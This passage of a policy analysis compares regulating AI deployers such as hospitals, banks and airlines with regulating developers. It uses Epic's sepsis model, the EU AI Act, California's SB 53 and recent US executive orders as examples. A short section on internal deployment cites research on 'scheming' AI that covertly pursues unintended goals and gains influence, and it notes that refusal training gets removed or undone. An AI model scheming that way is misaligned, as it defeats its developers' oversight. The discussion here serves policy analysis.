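| Medicare conditions for hospitals | Catch-all on patients' health and safety | Low for most duties, higher for local testing | All five, for tools used in patient care | Correction plan, then loss of Medicare payment | CMS has proposed no AI condition |
| Medicare requirements for nursing homes | Similar catch-all that adds residents' well-being | High if the duties are expensive | All five, perhaps through the yearly facility assessment | Fines, no payment for new residents, termination | CMS has repealed its staffing minimums |
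| Hospital accreditation | Medicare lets accreditors exceed its conditions | Low | All five | Loss of accreditation, though hospitals can switch | Voluntary AI certificate since June 2026 |
| State licenses | State licensing laws | Varies by state | Any that state law provides for | Fines, limits on a license, closure | New state duties, but federal opposition |
| Bank supervision | 12 U.S.C. 1831p-1 on operational standards | Low for a regulation | All five | Corrective plan, then an order | New limits on examiners |
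| Broker supervision | FINRA Rule 3110 | Low, though the rule fits AI agents imperfectly | Responsible person, training and testing of procedures | Fines and other discipline | FINRA applies existing rules to generative AI |
| Airline certification | Section 44701 and the safety management rule | Low for tools that affect flight safety | Parts of all five already, and the FAA could fill the gaps | Changed operating terms, loss of the certificate | The FAA's AI plans concern its own systems |

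For the three main sectors, the bigger obstacle is policy. Bank regulators have one of the best statutes for the purpose, yet they have just restricted examiners' power to criticize weak procedures. CMS and the FAA could each propose AI duties now but show no sign of doing so. A later administration could change course without new authority from Congress.

The sanctions differ more than the legal risks do. The FAA can deal with a small problem by changing a single operating term, while CMS has few penalties for hospitals short of stopping their payments.

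No federal agency has similar powers over AI developers in general. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software, and bank regulators can examine some companies that supply banks, but most AI systems need no federal approval before they go on sale.

### Who knows about a fault and who can fix it

Developers and deployers each need the other's information to judge a model's safety well. A developer knows what data it used to train the model and hears complaints from many customers, while a deployer such as a hospital knows which patients the model missed, how busy the nurses were and how late the laboratory results came back.

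AI agents often involve a third company. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the maker of a general-purpose model, the company that builds a product on it and the organization that uses the product. The model's maker usually has the most technical expertise, but it can't foresee every risk of connecting the model to particular tools and data. For example, the maker of the model behind a bank's customer-service agent may never have tested how the agent handles refunds.

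Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some faults are still best fixed in the model itself. If a model repeats private information from its training data, fixing the model once protects every product built on it. Otherwise, each product's maker has to add its own filter, which duplicates the work and is less reliable.

Epic's sepsis model had some faults that only Epic could fix and others that hospitals had to fix. Only Epic could remove antibiotics from the model's inputs, just as only Boeing could rewrite the 737 MAX's software, but each hospital has to choose the score that triggers its own alerts. A hospital can also switch the model off, which protects patients from false alarms but leaves them without any alert.

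A duty on the wrong party can make matters worse. Gardhouse and colleagues cite signs that some US software companies have shifted risk management onto users who lack the control to do it. Epic might test less itself if every hospital were legally required to test.

### Cost, speed and reversal

Under deployer rules, many organizations repeat some of the same work. If each of the 731 hospitals running Epic's second sepsis model spent $40,000 to test it, the total would be about $29 million. If $25,000 of each hospital's spending went to work that is the same everywhere, such as listing the model's known failures, Epic could do that work once for, say, $1 million and share the results. Each hospital would then spend only the other $15,000, testing the model on its own patients' data, and the total would fall to about $12 million.

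The saving depends on whether hospitals can trust Epic's results, which outside studies give them some reason to doubt. An independent laboratory could run the shared tests instead, and this would still cost far less than 731 separate tests.

The speed of regulation depends more on the legal instrument than on whom it covers. CMS took more than three years to finalize its antibiotic rule for hospitals, while the FAA can change an uncontested term for one airline in less than six weeks. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties for users of high-risk systems will apply in December 2027. The White House ordered a voluntary framework for developers in June 2026 and had it ready in August.

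Once a rule is in force, a developer can often comply faster than hospitals can, because one software update may reach every customer, while each hospital has to find and train staff. But updates don't always reach everyone. Epic's old sepsis model, for example, stayed in use for a long time.

Rules for deployers and rules for developers can both be short-lived. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months. ONC finalized the repeal of its disclosure rule for developers about ten months after proposing it. Colorado's legislature repealed a statute before it took effect that would have covered both deployers and developers.

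The benefits of a developer rule may outlast the rule. If a regulation had made Epic remove antibiotics from its model, Epic would have had little reason to put them back after a repeal. Local testing and staff training cost money every year, so a hospital could cut them from its next budget if a deployer rule were repealed.

### Uses that deployer rules miss

The existing powers work on organizations that need a regulator's permission, want its money or must open their records to it. Many other organizations also use AI for serious decisions. A retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, needs no federal license to hire, and no examiner reads its records every year. Laws against discrimination still apply, but they mostly help after someone has been harmed and complained.

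Rules for deployers leave an even larger gap when consumers use AI directly. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a child's fever needs a doctor has no compliance officer and can't run a local test. The EU AI Act also exempts personal, non-professional use from deployers' duties. The company that makes the chatbot is much better able to test its medical advice and add warnings.

The hardest gap to fill is AI that a company uses only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, call this "internal deployment" and expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code.

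Kwon and Casper explain that the internal version of a model can be riskier than the public one. Companies sometimes remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because researchers find an unrestricted model more useful. Companies may also let the internal version read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Stix and colleagues worry most about a "scheming" system, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system to help build its next model, the system could gain more resources and influence before anyone noticed.

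Much of the sample requirement would suit an AI company that does this, because the company is a deployer as well as a developer. A responsible officer, an inventory of internal models and a record of incidents would be useful. But none of the powers in the table covers an AI company's use of its own research tools. Outsiders also have little chance of finding a problem, because there are no customers to complain and no public product for researchers to test.

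### Problems a developer can't solve

Rules for developers have gaps too, partly because developers may lack local data. Epic could publish excellent test results without knowing which score should trigger an alert at a particular hospital. A change in a hospital's patients or laboratory can also make old results misleading, and the hospital is likely to notice first.

Staffing is also beyond a developer's control. Epic can recommend that a nurse check every alert, but it can't hire the nurse.

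Developers can prevent only some kinds of misuse. A hospital might use Epic's sepsis score to decide which patients can leave intensive care early, even though nobody has tested it for that purpose. Epic could forbid this in its contract but might never find out if a hospital did it anyway. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have even less control over what users do. They can still make some misuse harder before release, for example by training a model to refuse requests for dangerous information, but a determined user may be able to undo that training.

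### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both developers and deployers. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies partly by product, such as certain medical devices, and partly by use, such as deciding who gets a loan. Developers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. The main duties for deployers are in Articles 4, 26 and 27. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes these articles with the latest changes.

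Article 4, on "AI literacy" (the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly), applies to deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. Until July 2026, deployers had to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of literacy. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. A hospital could probably comply with a modest course, though the measures must take account of the staff's experience and how they will use the tool.

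Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems but is more demanding. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it if normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights
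- report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

This resembles much of the sample requirement and improves on it in one respect by expressly giving overseers authority and support. It has no general inventory requirement for private companies, though public bodies must register their use of certain systems. It also doesn't expressly require a local test before use.

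Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty covers certain high-risk uses by public bodies and private providers of public services, as well as the use of AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

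The Act would treat the hospital, bank and airline examples quite differently:

| AI tool | Likely treatment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sepsis model | High-risk as a medical device, so Article 26 applies from August 2, 2028, but probably not Article 27 |
| Bank's credit model | High-risk by use, so Articles 26 and 27 both apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Bank's customer-service agent | Probably not high-risk, so mainly Article 4 and duties to tell customers they are dealing with AI |
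| Airline's fuel-planning tool | Article 4, with any high-risk requirements left mainly to aviation law |

For banks, the EU relies partly on existing supervision. A bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the AI Act's basic duty to monitor a high-risk system. Congress could do the same to avoid giving American banks overlapping duties.

Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, but a change counts as substantial only if the original developer's assessment did not foresee or plan for it. If Epic had planned for each hospital to train the sepsis model on its own patients' data, a hospital that did so would probably remain a deployer.

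### Delays and weak points in the EU Act

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old, unchanged sepsis model without any Article 26 duties. Old models may need the most attention, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did.

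Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the deployers' duties as too general for AI agents. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people but specifies little of what those people must do. Monitoring depends largely on the developer's instructions. The rights assessment covers few private uses. Deployers must update it when circumstances change, but an agent's behavior may change too often for an occasional assessment to help much.

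Another criticism is that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures a developer specifies. If the instructions for a diagnostic tool call for a second doctor to review every urgent result, a hospital could assign one well-trained doctor and argue that it had met the duty to provide competent oversight. It could also cite Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organize its own resources.

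Contrary to the hospital's argument, the better reading of the Act is that a hospital can choose which doctor does the second review but can't skip the review. Article 26(1) separately requires it to follow the instructions for use, and the freedom in Article 26(3) is for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The Act would be clearer if it stated this limit directly.

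The instructions may also be poor, since a developer that has overlooked a weakness won't tell hospitals to watch for it. Under the sample requirement, a hospital would have to test the tool on its own patients regardless of the instructions, which would give it a better chance of finding the weakness.

The Act covers some AI that companies use only internally, because a developer can put a system into service for its "own use". But it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. An AI company could argue that this exemption covers a model that designs experiments, though that would be harder to argue if the model also reviewed the company's contracts.

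### California's SB 53 and the federal framework

US rules for developers are newer and mostly cover the largest models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Epic's sepsis model is far too small to be covered, and it can cause a different kind of harm.

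California's SB 53 covers AI that developers use internally. Kwon and Casper report that companies must send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect certain employees who raise concerns. But the state doesn't receive the test data behind the summaries and has no independent way to check them. Part of the law applies to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define "extensively". New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, requires developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers.

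President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary federal review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Just Security reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and did not include the statement that the order authorizes no mandatory license.

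The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it leaves out open models, which include some of the most advanced Chinese ones.

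It is debatable how voluntary the federal framework is. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, but noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a wider pattern of intervening in particular companies without clear rules for doing so.

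For a hospital or bank, the secrecy of federal reviews matters as much as the lack of a formal mandate. A bank that doesn't know what a model's federal review covered can't rely on it to reduce its own testing. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that business customers be able to find out what makes a model subject to review, even if some of the tests remain classified. The article also describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that would require independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems.

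Executive Order 14409 mentions rural hospitals and community banks only as organizations that need better cybersecurity tools. It does not require them to oversee the AI they use.

### The order against state AI laws

Federal policy is more hostile to state AI rules than to oversight by existing agencies. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

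The order can't cancel a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress or a federal agency with the necessary power would have to override it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so, and Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* calls this request the main mechanism of the administration's legislative framework.

The order puts rules for both developers and deployers at risk. It tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that force "AI developers or deployers" to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. It also says the administration's proposal to Congress should spare state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, and it leaves room for other exceptions. The exceptions it names don't include hospital licensing or health insurance, so California's duties for insurers that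 use AI could be vulnerable, depending on what Congress passes.

The order also calls for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be hard to defend in court after Loper Bright, because the FCC's main statute concerns communications by wire and radio. The FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over an AI developer's disclosures, while CMS could cite a provision on the safety of hospital patients.

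### Who should have the final say?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that developers should keep strong control over whether to release a model with dangerous abilities, because they usually learn of those abilities first. But Wang says the organization that authorizes a particular action should decide whether AI may take it. A model's developer doesn't know a hospital's patients or a bank's contracts, and it usually bears less of the harm from a bad decision. Wang calls this problem "authority without consequence".

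Wang works at a company and uses the paper to promote a record-keeping system from earlier work, so the paper's choice of criteria deserves some caution. The argument also has a gap, because the patient suffers far more than the hospital when a sepsis model fails. If authority should go to those who bear the consequences, that supports having someone supervise the hospital on the patient's behalf, as well as letting the hospital overrule Epic.

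The case for starting with deployers is strongest where a regulator already has the power to act. CMS, for example, could require a hospital to oversee an AI tool whether the developer was Epic, a foreign company or an anonymous group that posted an open model online, and it would not have to decide which models are advanced enough to regulate. Deployer rules also apply where the harm occurs, so they can address problems such as an unsuitable alert score or a shortage of nurses.

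Rules should target developers first when every copy of a model has the same fault, or when users can't protect themselves, as with consumers and many small hospitals. It would be reckless to wait for a deployer's incident report when a model could help someone attack a power grid, or when a developer never releases a dangerous system.

Most AI tools in hospitals, banks and airlines raise problems of both kinds, which is the best argument for combining the two approaches. Under combined rules, Epic would disclose its sepsis model's inputs and test results, and warn every customer about a serious fault. Each hospital would choose the score that triggers an alert, test it on its own patients, provide the staff and report missed cases to Epic. A regulator could then tell whether Epic or the hospital had failed.

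Sharing responsibility between developers and deployers can also leave neither accountable. Epic could blame a hospital's testing for a missed case, and the hospital could blame Epic's documents. The rules would need to assign each task to one party and require each to give the other the information it needs. US aviation rules do only half of this for software, because they require an airline to warn its vendor of a hazard but don't generally require the vendor to respond.
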